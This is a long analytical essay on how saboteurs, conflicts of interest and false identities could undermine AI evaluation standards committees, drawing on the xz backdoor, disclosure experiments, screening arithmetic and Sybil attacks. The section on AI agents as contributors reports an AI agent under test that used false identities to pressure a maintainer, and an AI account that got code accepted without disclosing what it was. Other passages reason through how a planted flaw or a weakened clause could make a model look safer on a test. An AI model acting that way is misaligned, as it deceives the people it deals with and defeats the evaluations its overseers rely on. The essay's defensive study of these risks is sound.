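The Linux kernel's written rule on contributors' names was stricter than its practice. *What is considered a real name?*, a 2022 explanation for new contributors, defined a real name as one that friends or colleagues could confirm in court, whether or not it matched the person's identity papers. An alias used only for submitting code did not count. In February 2023 Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, replaced "real name" with "known identity" and dropped the ban on pseudonyms, though anonymous contributions remain forbidden. He wrote in the note to his change, *Documentation* (2023), that the kernel had always accepted nicknames.

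"Known identity" does not specify who must know the person, or how well. Jia Tan would probably have passed under either wording, because the name looked ordinary and Collin knew the person using it, though only through email. The old rule was a bigger obstacle for an honest person with an obvious nickname than for Jia Tan.

Git, the program that most open-source projects use to record changes, adopted similar language in 2025. The proposal, carlson's *SubmittingPatches*, describes a real name as common but not required. In the discussion, the kernel developer Theodore Ts'o gave sanctions as a reason, separate from copyright, for refusing anonymous contributors. Several countries restrict dealings with certain companies, and an anonymous contributor might be working for one of them.

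Debian has traditionally checked identity more carefully. *Key Signing and The Identity Problem* (2005) describes how a new developer needed a digital signing key that an existing developer had vouched for. The existing developer compared the applicant's face with a photo ID, and the name on the ID with the name on the key. A separate process tested whether the applicant was suitable. Debian now also accepts endorsements from several members in place of the ID check, and allows pseudonyms or anonymity "in certain circumstances".

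False identities are a particular concern for Debian because its members elect officers with one vote each. A reader points out in LWN's *Comments on "Key signing in the pandemic era"* that a good record of work does not stop someone from having several identities, because experience building one makes the next easier. Standards bodies that count individual votes have the same problem, since a committee could judge every contribution perfectly and still let one person vote twice.

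### Identity checks after xz

Neither Linux nor Git tightened its rule on names in response to the xz attack. A year after the attack, Linux removed a leftover ban on pseudonyms from another page of its instructions (Askar's *docs* (2025)), and Git relaxed its rule that summer.

In LWN's *Verify the identity of developers* (2024), a reader discussion, one participant suggested that GitHub should require real names and verify every contributor's identity, so that projects could reserve key roles for people with a clear track record who live in a Western country, where prosecutors could reach them. Another reader objected that the residence condition would discriminate against most of the world, and that without it a hostile state could give its agents as many genuine documents as they needed. epa (2024) replied that no check is foolproof, but that it was embarrassing how easily a fake person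 could become a maintainer. Both readers have a point, since a passport check would seriously hinder a lone impostor, though it would do little to stop a state.

Sam James, a developer of the Gentoo distribution who had been part of the xz community since before Tan arrived, thought that no check on the chain of trust would have helped. Collin had signed Tan's key, which is how one member shows that they accept another's key, and had agreed to Tan's role, although James says Collin felt pressured into it.

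Several other proposals would have protected honest developers from theft. In Debian's email thread on the back door, one participant recommended hardware keys that the owner must touch for each signature. This stops a thief who has broken into a developer's computer, but it would not have stopped Tan, who would have been the key's owner. openSUSE's *XZ backdoor brainstorming* includes more relevant ideas, such as having an automated system build releases that others can reproduce from the public code. This is a form of content review that would work the same way whoever the maintainer was.

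The Linux kernel already has a stricter system for its own developers, who need signatures from two others to join its network of trusted keys. The *Kernel Maintainer PGP guide*, in the kernel's documentation, explains that the project trusts its developers and never its servers, which attackers broke into in 2011. This makes the choice of developers especially important. The Linux Foundation's group wants to replace the system with digital credentials showing that someone is a real person known to others, and planned to have a version ready for the kernel's maintainers to review in October 2026. *Cryptographic Proofs of Personhood* (Reed, Gore and Montgomery, 2026) gives the xz attack as one reason for the change. But Tan may well have been one real person, whom Collin would have vouched for.

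### AI agents as contributors

Tan's method took years of work, which limited how many projects one person could attack. AI agents could do much of that work. In August 2026, AISI's *Incident Report* disclosed that an agent being tested had used false identities to pressure a real open-source maintainer, who refused.

An earlier case involved no known attack. In February 2026 an account called "Kai Gritun" emailed Nolan Lawson, who maintains a database program, and offered to contribute. It identified itself in the email as an autonomous AI agent, according to CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026). But the account had already got code accepted by well-known projects without disclosing that, as Apostol reports in *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection*. It had proposed more than 100 changes in two weeks.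 Lawson's employer, the security company Socket, calls this "reputation farming" and warns that such a record could later be used in an attack. Socket sells protection against such attacks, but the xz case makes its warning plausible.

Some projects now have rules for AI contributions. LLVM, which makes tools that turn code into working programs, adopted a "human in the loop" policy in January 2026, according to *Open Source Project LLVM Says Yes to AI-Generated Code* (Rudra, 2026). Contributors may use any AI tool, but they must read the result, take responsibility for it and label substantial AI content. AI agents need human approval to act in the project's online spaces, except for one approved maintenance bot. The policy covers design proposals and comments as well as code, so a standards body could copy much of it.

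The Linux kernel has a comparable rule, published with Linux 7.0 according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). Under the kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*, only a human can sign off a patch and take responsibility for it. An assistant that finds and fixes a bug must leave the reporting to a person.

LLVM introduced its policy mainly because low-quality AI contributions were wasting reviewers' time. Neither policy provides a way to confirm that a human is behind an account, so someone who runs ten agents under ten invented names could sign off for all of them. The rules do let a project expel such an account without proving that its code was malicious.

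### What carries over to standards work

The social tactics used in the xz attack would work well on a standards committee. Few members do the writing, and an editor with hundreds of comments to answer may be as tired as Collin was. A newcomer could begin by correcting references, then draft replies to comments, and eventually take over as editor, and the committee would probably welcome the help. Invented supporters would also be useful, particularly where the public can comment on drafts, and if the standard is late they have a respectable reason to demand a faster process.

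But most standards bodies are harder to join. Tan needed only an email address, whereas a national body, company or government usually has to choose a standards expert. To admit someone with a false identity, that sponsor would have to be careless, deceived or complicit. The IETF is much closer to open source because anyone can join a mailing list.

The larger difference is that people run code. Freund found the back door because it slowed his computer down, which he would have noticed no matter who wrote it. A weakened standard may not cause any such symptom. In the invented test described earlier, cutting the attempts from ten to three turns a fail into a pass, and the lower score makes the model look safer. Someone could discover this by running both versions on the same model, so the numerical parts of an evaluation standard can be tested if anyone thinks to do it. But nobody can run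 a clause that asks for "appropriate" testing, and its weakness may appear only when a developer and a regulator disagree about what it means.

Standards also take longer to repair than software. Debian returned to a safe version of xz within a day, but a European standard has to be redrafted and voted on again, and then the national editions must change. Even if the Commission withdraws its citation of the standard, companies may keep using the text.

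Git records who submitted each change and when, so the Linux kernel's developers could find the University of Minnesota's patches and recheck them. In a standards committee, the editor often merges several people's suggestions into one sentence, and CEN and CENELEC keep their working documents confidential. A committee that discovered a saboteur might not be able to tell which clauses to recheck unless its editor had recorded who proposed each change and when.

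## How well disclosure and screening work: experiments and arithmetic

A committee that can't trace its clauses back to the people who wrote them depends on earlier checks, mainly declarations of interest and screening of members. Psychologists have run experiments on how declaring an interest affects the advice people give. Screening is hard to test in a similar way with real saboteurs, but arithmetic can give a rough estimate of how many it would catch and how many honest people it would wrongly flag.

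### Advice about jars of coins

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested disclosure of conflicts of interest and found that it could make matters worse. The same could happen if the secretly paid consultant named his client, even though the other members would presumably treat his argument for fewer attempts with more caution.

Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes the experiment. The 147 participants were students at Carnegie Mellon University. Some were estimators, who saw each of six jars of coins for about ten seconds, from about three feet away, and guessed its value. They earned more for accurate guesses. The others were advisers, who examined the jars closely, knew that each held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggestion for an estimator.

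One group of advisers earned more when the estimator guessed accurately. The other two groups earned more when the estimator guessed too high, and the experimenters told the estimators about this conflict in only one of those groups. All advisers also gave a private estimate, with a bonus for accuracy, so the experimenters could see how far each suggestion departed from what the adviser believed.

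| Average | Paid for accuracy | Conflict not disclosed | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Gap between suggestion and estimator's guess | $3.61 | $5.17 | $7.64 |
| Estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure raised the average suggestion by $4, but the gap between suggestion and guess grew by only about $2.50. The estimators' errors were 30% larger with disclosure than without it. They also earned less with disclosure, although that difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

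*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examined two reasons advisers might behave like this. One is strategic exaggeration, in which advisers inflate their advice because they expect the listener to discount it. The other is moral licensing, in which advisers feel freer to mislead someone who has been warned.

The coin experiment has a weakness, because participants tended to underestimate the value of the jars and inflated advice could therefore help them by accident. The jars were worth $18.16 on average, and the average guess after disclosure was $18.14, although individual guesses were further off. Cain and his colleagues ran a second experiment in which 261 people estimated the prices of four houses in Pittsburgh, a task they were better at. Advisers with a conflict suggested $236,137 on average if they kept quiet about it and $255,394 if they had to disclose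 it in their own handwriting. Those paid for accuracy suggested about $204,500. The estimators discounted the advice significantly, which tended to make their estimates more accurate, but disclosure still affected both sides' earnings much as it had in the coin experiment.

People have trouble ignoring a number once they have heard it. Cain and Moore asked 112 students to estimate quantities such as the population of the United States, after showing them a figure that was 50% too high or too low. The figure strongly influenced the answers. Reading a warning that someone was trying to push their answers up or down made no significant difference.

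On a standards committee, the consultant might respond to a disclosure rule by proposing one attempt per task instead of three. The others could then persuade him to accept three and feel that they had allowed for his bias. In the invented test with a 20% limit, three attempts would still turn a fail into a pass.

### When advisers can refuse the money

The advisers in the coin experiment could not avoid the conflict, but Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, let theirs choose whether to avoid it. Each adviser saw a grid of 900 dots and learned exactly how many were filled in. The person they advised saw only nine of the dots and earned $5 for an estimate within ten of the right number.

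In the first experiment, every adviser had a conflict of interest, earning $5 if the estimate was too high and $10 if it was at least 100 dots too high. Disclosure again made the advice worse. Suggestions averaged 92 dots too high when the conflict was disclosed and 29 when it was hidden.

In the second experiment, advisers could instead choose to earn $5 for an accurate estimate. Without disclosure, 63% took the conflicted deal, but 33% did if they would have to disclose it. The average exaggeration fell from 62 dots to 8, and the share of people who estimated correctly rose from 14% to 35%. In a third experiment, with 248 university alumni as advisers, disclosure cut the share who took the conflicted deal from 39% to 16%. When disclosure was optional, 20 of 85 advisers took the deal, and all 65 who refused it told the other person so.

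The improvement came from advisers who turned the deal down. Disclosure did not make the remaining conflicted advisers more honest. In the third experiment, they exaggerated by about 144 dots when they could stay silent and 146 when they had to disclose.

A disclosure rule should therefore help most with interests that people can avoid. The consultant could refuse the developer's money, whereas an employee would have to change jobs. But advisers who refused the deal in the second experiment earned less, an average of $1.79 compared with $3.33 for those who took it. An AI developer could offer far more, so the experiment is weak evidence of how many consultants would refuse.

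Nobody in the mandatory condition could lie about the deal, because the experimenters controlled what the other person learned. On a real committee, a consultant can leave a client off the form, and someone who joined to weaken a test would have even less reason to fill it in truthfully. These experiments therefore show how people behave when a disclosure rule works, but most of the written rules for standards bodies don't guarantee that anyone checks the answers.

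### Reviews and later experiments

Later researchers have tried to explain why disclosure helps in some settings and backfires in others. *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms* (Sah, 2019) found that disclosure made advice less biased where advisers thought the norm was to put clients first, and more biased where they thought everyone looked after themselves. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (Deck and Tracy) found that, in a market with coin jars, concern for reputation curbed self-serving advice only when there was no disclosure.

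Disclosing a conflict of interest can also put pressure on the person being advised. In six experiments, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people who learned of an adviser's conflict could trust the advice less yet feel more pressure to follow it, because they felt obliged to help the adviser (*The Burden of Disclosure*). Committee members could feel similar pressure to vote against a stricter test if they know it would cost a colleague's employer money.

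Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, distrust many of the favourable results because they think disclosure does best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. The dot experiments may have this problem, since the advisers knew the exact answer. A committee member who argues for three attempts may believe what he says, in which case his colleagues could find it harder to decide how much to discount his argument.

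Experts may not use the disclosures they receive. *Study*, a Carnegie Mellon press release carried by Lab Manager, reports that telling scientific journals' reviewers about authors' conflicts had no effect on how they rated the papers. The reviewers may have judged the work on its merits, or they may not have known what to do with the information. The second possibility is more worrying for a standards body, because a declaration that changes nobody's judgement protects the committee only if it deters people from taking money that creates a conflict.

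In *The paradox of disclosure*, Sah (2023) reviews this research and concludes that disclosure's effect on advisers matters as much as what recipients do with the information. She recommends involving an outside third party and giving people time to deliberate. There is less evidence on alternatives to disclosure. Graham and colleagues (2025) reviewed studies of conflict-of-interest policies in biomedical research and call for more evaluation of policies other than disclosure.

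### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

Screening doesn't rely entirely on people telling the truth, but it is difficult because saboteurs are presumably rare. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) examined this problem for the US government, which used polygraphs to look for spies among its employees. A polygraph records heart rate and other physical reactions while someone answers questions.

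The Council imagined 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and a test with an accuracy index of 0.90. With such a test, a randomly chosen spy would score as more suspicious than a randomly chosen loyal employee nine times out of ten. The Council thought real polygraph screening would be less accurate. It calculated the results for two thresholds, one sensitive and one that limits false alarms.

| Threshold | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Loyal employees who fail | Share of failures who are spies |
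|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| Limits false alarms | 2 | 8 | 39 | 4.9% |

In the Council's simplified model, the suspicion scores of spies and loyal employees form two overlapping bell curves of equal width. An index of 0.90 means that the centre of the spies' curve is about 1.8 standard deviations higher than that of the loyal employees' curve. A threshold low enough to catch 80% of the spies also catches the 16% of loyal employees with the highest scores. Because there are 999 loyal employees for every spy, nearly everyone who fails is loyal. A higher threshold clears most of these loyal employees but misses eight spies. The Council warns against taking the exact numbers literally, though it expects any credible model to give results of similar size.

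The same test would look excellent in a criminal investigation where 5,000 of the 10,000 people tested were guilty. Between 83% and 98% of those who failed would be guilty, depending on the threshold. According to the National Research Council, the number of false alarms per spy depends far more on the base rate (the share of people tested who are guilty) than on the test's accuracy or threshold.

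Some people also prepare for real tests. The Council found that some countermeasures could fool an examiner under laboratory conditions, and worried that serious spies would have the motive and resources to use them. Its accuracy estimates came from 57 studies of specific incidents, mostly mock crimes. Questions about a specific incident, such as "did you take the file yesterday?", are much clearer than a screening question such as "have you ever betrayed a secret?"

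The Council concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough to rely on for screening federal employees. It saw some value in deterrence, since people who believe in the test may decide not to apply or may confess. But an agency that believes in the test may neglect its other security measures. Six years later, the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009) still listed as an issue for Congress whether the department should continue polygraph screening.

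### One saboteur among 143 members

The same arithmetic applies to a standards committee. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a committee has 143 members, the number of people Corporate Europe Observatory identified on JTC 21, and that one of them is a saboteur. Suppose also that a background check catches 80% of saboteurs and wrongly flags 5% of honest members. On average, the check produces $1\times 0.8=0.8$ correct flags and $142\times 0.05=7.1$ false ones, so about one flag in ten is right.

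In general, if a committee has $N$ members and $m$ saboteurs, and the check catches a share $s$ of saboteurs and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the others, the share of flags that are right is roughly

$$\frac{ms}{ms+(N-m)f}.$$

The table varies the inputs for a committee of 143. All the rates are illustrative and don't describe any real check.

| Saboteurs | Caught | Honest members flagged | Correct flags | False flags | Share right |
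|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 5% | 0.8 | 7.1 | 10% |
| 1 | 95% | 5% | 0.95 | 7.1 | 12% |
| 1 | 80% | 1% | 0.8 | 1.4 | 36% |
| 1 | 80% | 16% | 0.8 | 22.7 | 3% |
| 5 | 80% | 5% | 4.0 | 6.9 | 37% |
| 1 per 1,000 people | 80% | 5% | 0.11 | 7.1 | 1.6% |

Flagging fewer honest members greatly improves the share of flags that are correct, while catching more saboteurs barely improves it. The last row uses the Council's rate of one spy per thousand employees, at which only about one committee in seven would contain a saboteur. The first row assumes one saboteur among 143 members, which is seven times that rate. This pessimistic assumption makes the check look more accurate than it would at the Council's rate.

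You couldn't tell from the number of flags whether a committee had a saboteur. A completely honest committee would average about 7.2 flags, compared with 7.9 for a committee with one saboteur, and the number would typically vary by two or three from one committee to the next.

A second check can reduce the share of flags that are false. Suppose everyone flagged goes through another check with the same error rates, and the two checks err independently. On average, 0.64 correct flags and 0.36 false ones remain, so nearly two flags in three are right. But the chance of missing the saboteur rises from 20% to 36%. The checks also may not be independent, since a forged CV that deceives the first investigator could deceive the second. The National Research Council found no serious studies of screening that combined several methods, and knew of no more accurate follow-up test for people who failed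 a polygraph.

The response to a flag matters as much as the error rates. If the committee in the first example expelled everyone flagged, it would lose seven honest experts on average and still have a one in five chance of keeping the saboteur. If it only reviewed their contributions more closely, a false flag would waste a few hours. The Council likewise advised that a failed polygraph should lead at most to further investigation and should not be the sole basis for a decision about anyone's job.

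Undisclosed interests are a better target for screening than sabotage because they are probably more common and payments leave records. If 15 of the 143 members were hiding a client, the original check would produce 12 correct flags and 6.4 false ones, so about two in three flags would be correct.

A real check would probably catch far fewer than 80% of saboteurs, because an investigator would have almost nothing to find on people like the NSA's employees.

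### Accidental errors as cover

A committee could instead look for suspicious work and ask who produced it. But AI evaluations contain a lot of honest mistakes, and a planted flaw would look like many of them.

FrontierMath, the mathematics benchmark that OpenAI funded, shows how common mistakes can be even in tests that experts write and vet. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that people would check the review's findings. The corrected version came out on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) puts the share of problems with errors at 42%.

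| | Problems before | Corrected | Removed | Problems after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4, the hardest | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 |

Nothing in Epoch AI's account suggests that anyone planted these errors. Very hard problems are difficult to check, and few people are qualified to check them.

Suppose that every problem in a benchmark of 350 has an independent 42% chance of containing an honest error. The benchmark would have 147 errors on average, but a count nine higher or lower would be quite normal. A saboteur could add ten errors without making the total look unusual.

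The kind of error wouldn't necessarily give the saboteur away either. If the answer key is wrong, the evaluator marks a correct solution as a failure and the model's score falls, whether the error was accidental or deliberate. The lower score makes a model look less capable on an ordinary mathematics benchmark, but safer on a test of dangerous tasks. In the invented test with a 20% limit, marking 12 completed tasks out of 100 as failures was enough for the model to pass.

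Comparing authors would reveal more than counting errors, but only if honest errors were rare. In a hypothetical group of 60 authors who each write ten problems, one is a saboteur who puts errors in eight of his. If honest authors make errors in 42% of their problems, each has about a 1.7% chance of making at least eight. About one of the 59 honest authors would therefore do so by chance, and error counts alone wouldn't distinguish that author from the saboteur. If honest authors made errors in only 5% of their problems, almost none would reach eight, and the saboteur would be easy to identify.

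Ordinary quality control therefore helps against sabotage by removing planted flaws along with accidental ones. It also makes an author whose work has an abnormal number of flaws easier to spot, but only if there is a record of who wrote what.

A single flaw is weak evidence against whoever introduced it. Suppose each member of the committee of 143 drafts one clause. The saboteur's clause certainly has a serious flaw, and each honest member's has a 20% chance of one. Honest members would then write 28.4 flawed clauses on average, compared with the saboteur's one, so the author of a flawed clause has only about a 3% chance of being the saboteur.

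### Two worlds with the same known cases

None of this arithmetic says how many saboteurs there really are. The known cases don't either, and they also can't show how well vetting works. Suppose that $a$ people try to sabotage standards, vetting turns away a share $v$ of them, and outsiders later expose a share $e$ of those who get through. The number of known cases is then

$$K=a(1-v)e.$$

The record gives only $K$, and very different combinations of the other three numbers can produce the same $K$. The table shows two hypothetical scenarios, each with six known cases.

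| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| People who attempt sabotage | 12 | 600 |
| Turned away by vetting | 0 | 480 |
| Get through | 12 | 120 |
| Exposed later | 6 | 6 |
| Never exposed | 6 | 114 |

Suppose that in World A sabotage is rare and vetting is useless, while in World B sabotage is common and vetting stops 80% of it. The 480 people turned away in World B look like ordinary rejected applicants, so nobody records them as saboteurs. A historian in either world would find the same six cases and might notice that vetting had failed in every one. This would be true in both worlds because a saboteur who is turned away never becomes a famous case.

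Abolishing vetting would change nothing in World A, but in World B it would raise the number of saboteurs who got through from 120 to at least 600.

Finding no saboteurs would be weak evidence that there were none. If 20 saboteurs had got through and each had an independent 5% chance of exposure, there would be a 36% chance that none had been exposed. Known cases, such as the xz back door, are probably unrepresentative because careful saboteurs are harder to catch.

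Polygraph studies of real investigations have a similar problem. Researchers often have no independent way to establish who was lying, and the examination itself sometimes affects the outcome of the case. For instance, researchers count the test as correct when a suspect fails it and then confesses under questioning, but they may miss the error when a liar passes and never confesses. The National Research Council judged that such studies were highly likely to overestimate the polygraph's accuracy.

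Even so, the Council put rough limits on the base rate. It noted that the FBI had caught one major spy among perhaps 100,000 agents in its history. Even if the true number of spies were ten times as high, the rate would be one in 10,000. This limit depends on an assumption about how many spies escape notice, and the FBI had strong reasons to look for them. A standards committee that has never looked for saboteurs can't assume that it has found even one in ten.

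A standards body could learn more by testing its own checks. With its leadership's agreement, it could insert 20 known flaws into practice drafts and see how many the reviewers found. If they found 14, the estimated detection rate for flaws of that kind would be 70%, although a clever saboteur might plant subtler ones. It could test its vetting in the same way, with invented applicants. It should tell reviewers about the tests beforehand, which the University of Minnesota's researchers did not do, and remove any remaining flaws before publication.

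## Should pseudonymous or untraceable participants be admitted?

A committee can't run a background check on people who won't give their names. It could turn them away, or admit them and protect itself by other means. Nobody appears to have published a position on this for AI evaluation standards. The closest debates concern peer review, online communities and computer networks.

Whether to admit a pseudonymous participant depends largely on whether anyone in the process can trace them. For instance, the committee may know an expert only as "Marlowe" while its secretary has seen her passport.

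### Reasons to admit them

Suppose an engineer at an AI developer knows that her company's model passes a published safety test only because the company trained it to recognise the test's prompts. The people writing the next version of the test need to know this. But her contract probably forbids her to tell them, and she could lose her job if she told them under her own name. A researcher living under an authoritarian government might risk prison for criticising a test the government wants its models to pass.

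*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) argues that people need to feel anonymous, as well as be anonymous, before they will speak without fear of retribution. It quotes the US Supreme Court, which called anonymous speech "an honorable tradition of advocacy and of dissent". With a pseudonym, the engineer would still be bound by her contract but would be harder to find, though perhaps not much harder if only a dozen people knew about the training.

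A sound objection to a test is also sound whoever makes it. At a theoretical computer science conference in 2023, reviewers assessed papers without seeing the authors' names, then learned the names and could revise their reviews. Most reported that they had not known or been able to guess who the authors were. *The Role of Author Identities in Peer Review* (Shah, 2023) found that reviewers later changed the overall score in 7.1% of reviews, and that these changes had no significant link to the rank of the authors' institutions. So the reviewers could do most of their work without names. But a reader can check a proof line by line, which nobody can do with a vague clause in a standard. The organisers also had the authors' names throughout.

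Identity checks may also exclude honest people while admitting saboteurs. The NSA took part in the work on Dual EC under its own name, and any well-funded saboteur can hire someone with a real passport and career. An honest person who is afraid of her employer can't hire someone to take part in her place.

Peer review at AI conferences provides some evidence of this. Shah, Bok and colleagues (2025), in *Identity Theft in AI Conference Peer Review*, describe 94 false profiles of reviewers and senior reviewers. Dishonest researchers signed up under the name and publication record of a real colleague, gave an email address that they controlled themselves, and tried to get their own papers assigned to this "reviewer". Some ran several profiles at once. All 94 profiles had a confirmed email address, and 92 of the addresses belonged to reputable universities, many of which let members create aliases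 that resemble someone else's name. Meanwhile, a surprising number of suitable reviewers have no university address. A rule that required one would therefore have shut out honest people and let in at least 92 of the 94 impostors. (These are the impostors who got past the email check, so they can't show how many others it stopped.)

### Reasons to keep them out

The same fraud is also a good argument against admitting people whom nobody can identify, since the impostors used false identities to approve their own work. The platform's staff spent a great deal of time finding them. A conference that knows who is responsible can ban that person from publishing or inform their employer. If the person is untraceable, it can only close the account, and they can open another the next day.

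Someone who has used one pseudonym for years has a reputation to lose, which gives them some reason to behave well. But "Jia Tan" spent more than two years building a reputation in the xz project and gave it up for a single attack.

An untraceable member can also declare no interests, and nobody can check this against a contract or a company register. The secretly paid consultant from the earlier example would be less likely to be exposed than under any of the current rules, because even a former colleague who knew about his client would not recognise him.

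Legal duties are another obstacle. If a member proposes a scoring method and a company later demands royalties for it, the standards body needs to know whether the member worked for that company. It also needs someone it can hold to a licensing promise. Competition law creates a similar problem. If the officers of the engineers' society in the boiler case had been untraceable, Hydrolevel could presumably still have sued the society, but it might never have found the rival company behind the letter.

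### One person in five seats

One untraceable person can also pose as several. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, Microsoft Research, 2002) shows how hard this is to prevent in computer networks that give the same job to several machines so that one bad machine can't spoil the result. The protection fails if several of the machines are really one machine using forged identities, which is called a Sybil attack.

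If no trusted authority certifies identities, the only direct way to find out whether two strangers are different people is to give them a task that one person could not do alone. Douceur proved that someone with ten times the minimum resources needed to participate can still pass as ten people. If the tests are not simultaneous, one person can take them under as many names as they like.

Letting accepted members vouch for newcomers does not solve the problem. Suppose a newcomer needs $q$ vouchers. If $q$ dishonest members have already joined, they can vouch for any number of invented people. Even a lone outsider with minimal resources can exploit the system if the honest members do their checks at different times. If there are $C$ honest members, the outsider can approach them in separate groups of $q$, use a different name with each group, and end up with

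$$\left\lfloor \frac{C}{q} \right\rfloor$$

accepted identities. With 20 honest members and a rule that requires four vouchers, that makes five.

Douceur found that a network without a trusted authority could prevent this only if all participants had nearly equal resources, everyone validated all the identities at the same time, and each newcomer needed more participants to vouch for them than there were dishonest participants. He considered these conditions unrealistic for a large network. His proof is about computers, so it applies to committees only by analogy. A committee is small enough to meet in person, where one person can't pose as two. *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) explores a formal version of this idea, called pseudonym parties, at which people obtain a digital token by turning up in person. Committees that meet online lose much of this protection. Adler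 and colleagues note that criminals have already used convincing AI-generated video to impersonate executives on calls.

How much false members affect a vote depends on the voting rule. Suppose one person holds five of a committee's 20 seats under false names. The committee then has only 16 people, one of whom has a quarter of the votes. The table assumes that everyone votes and shows how many of the 15 honest members the saboteur needs on their side. The numbers in brackets show how many would be needed if the five false members were not there.

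| Votes required to pass a text | Honest members needed to pass it | Honest members needed to block it |
|---|---|---|
| More than half | 6 (8) | 5 (8) |
| At least two-thirds | 9 (10) | 2 (6) |
| At least three-quarters | 10 (12) | 1 (4) |

With a simple majority, a weak test could pass even if nine of the 15 honest members opposed it. A higher threshold makes this harder but makes blocking a stricter test much easier. Under the two-thirds rule, a stricter test could fail even if 13 of the 15 honest members supported it.

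Working groups often decide by consensus instead. False members may be even more useful there to whoever controls them, because agreement between independent experts is persuasive. Suppose an honest expert has a 30% chance of mistaking a bad clause for a good one. The chance that five experts would all independently make this mistake is $0.3^5$, or about one in 400, so a convenor who hears five experts support the clause could reasonably conclude that it is good. If all five are one person, their agreement counts as only one opinion. Corporate Europe Observatory's source described much the same effect with real people, when experts from seven countries turned out to have the same line manager.

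### A confidential register

According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, trusted certification is the only approach that could eliminate Sybil attacks completely, but somebody has to check by hand or in person that each participant is a different person. A standards body with 200 experts could manage this, though it would be slow for a network with millions of users. If each check took three hours (an invented figure), one employee would need nearly four months to check all 200 experts.

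The body could do these checks and still keep some names from the committee:

1. The applicant shows her identity papers to a registrar, who works for the secretariat and has no role in the committee. She also lists her employers, clients and shareholdings.
2. The registrar checks the papers, compares the list with public records and makes sure that she is not already a member under another name.
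3. The committee receives her pseudonym and a broad description, such as "works for an AI developer".
4. If the committee discusses something that affects one of her interests, the registrar tells the chair that she must stand aside.
5. The registrar reveals her name only on conditions that the body has published in advance, for instance if a panel finds that she lied or if someone claims a patent on text she proposed.

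Shah and colleagues' findings suggest that the registrar should not rely on an email address. They recommend checking that the applicant's earlier papers came from the same account, looking especially closely at profiles created shortly before a deadline, and searching regularly for duplicates. They also favour vouching, provided the voucher faces consequences if the newcomer cheats. The threat of consequences would deter honest members from vouching carelessly, but it would not deter Douceur's group of dishonest members from vouching for people they have invented.

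A register could give a committee information that JTC 21's members lack today. For example, the registrar could announce that three pseudonymous members have the same employer, without naming the members or the employer. The convenor could then treat agreement among them with more caution.

But each published detail makes it easier to guess who someone is. Suppose Marlowe could be any of 5,000 people who work for AI developers. Three unrelated details that each fit one person in ten would narrow the candidates to five. The registrar would therefore have to choose between telling the committee enough about Marlowe's interests and protecting her identity.

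The body also has to trust its registrar, who could admit invented members or sell the names. An outside auditor could inspect a sample of the records, but would then also know some of the names.

A leak would be worse, because it could expose every pseudonymous member at once, along with everything they had written since they joined. If the chance of a leak were 2% a year (again an invented figure), the chance of at least one in ten years would be about 18%. An employer that sued over a breach of confidence might also persuade a court to order the registrar to hand over a name.

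Deleting the records soon after publication would limit the damage, but some misconduct comes to light years later. James's part in the boiler letter became public four years after he helped write it, and Rambus began demanding royalties three years after it left the committee for memory chips. A compromise might be to keep each record for a fixed number of years, divided between two organisations so that neither could identify a member alone.

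### Personhood credentials

A personhood credential proves that its holder is a real person without revealing which person. Adler and colleagues, who include employees of OpenAI and Microsoft, proposed such credentials mainly as a defence against AI systems that pose as people online. They disclose in their acknowledgements that OpenAI's chief executive co-founded a company that helped develop one such system, World ID, and state that the paper doesn't endorse it.

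To join a committee this way, an applicant would first get a credential from an issuer, such as a government, which checks that she is a real person who has not had one from it before. Her device stores the credential. When she joins the committee, the device produces a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical proof that she holds a valid credential that nobody has yet used to join this committee, which reveals nothing else. She then gets a pseudonym that works only there. The issuer doesn't learn where she used the credential, and even if the issuer and the committee compared their records, they could not identify her from it.

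This would make one sanction, expulsion, effective against an unknown person. The committee could refuse her credential from then on, so she could not simply return under a new name.

The limit of one credential per person applies to each issuer separately. Adler and colleagues want several issuers so that none has too much power, and they accept that one person could then hold a few credentials. This is reasonable for a social network but risky for a committee that counts votes. If the committee accepted credentials from five issuers, one person could take five seats and, with the votes of two honest members, block a stricter test under the two-thirds rule. The committee would probably have to accept only one issuer, which would exclude people who couldn't get a credential from it or were afraid to apply.

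The technology is also not quite ready. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, describes a version for websites that relies on the digital identity wallets EU countries must offer. A wallet would present state-issued identity data to an issuer, which would return a limited number of anonymous tokens. But Porcelli explains that the current wallet design lets a user delete a pseudonym and get another, so an issuer can't be sure that it is limiting tokens per person rather than per pseudonym. The tokens also don't let a website recognise a returning visitor. A committee member needs a lasting pseudonym, which Porcelli leaves to a later version.

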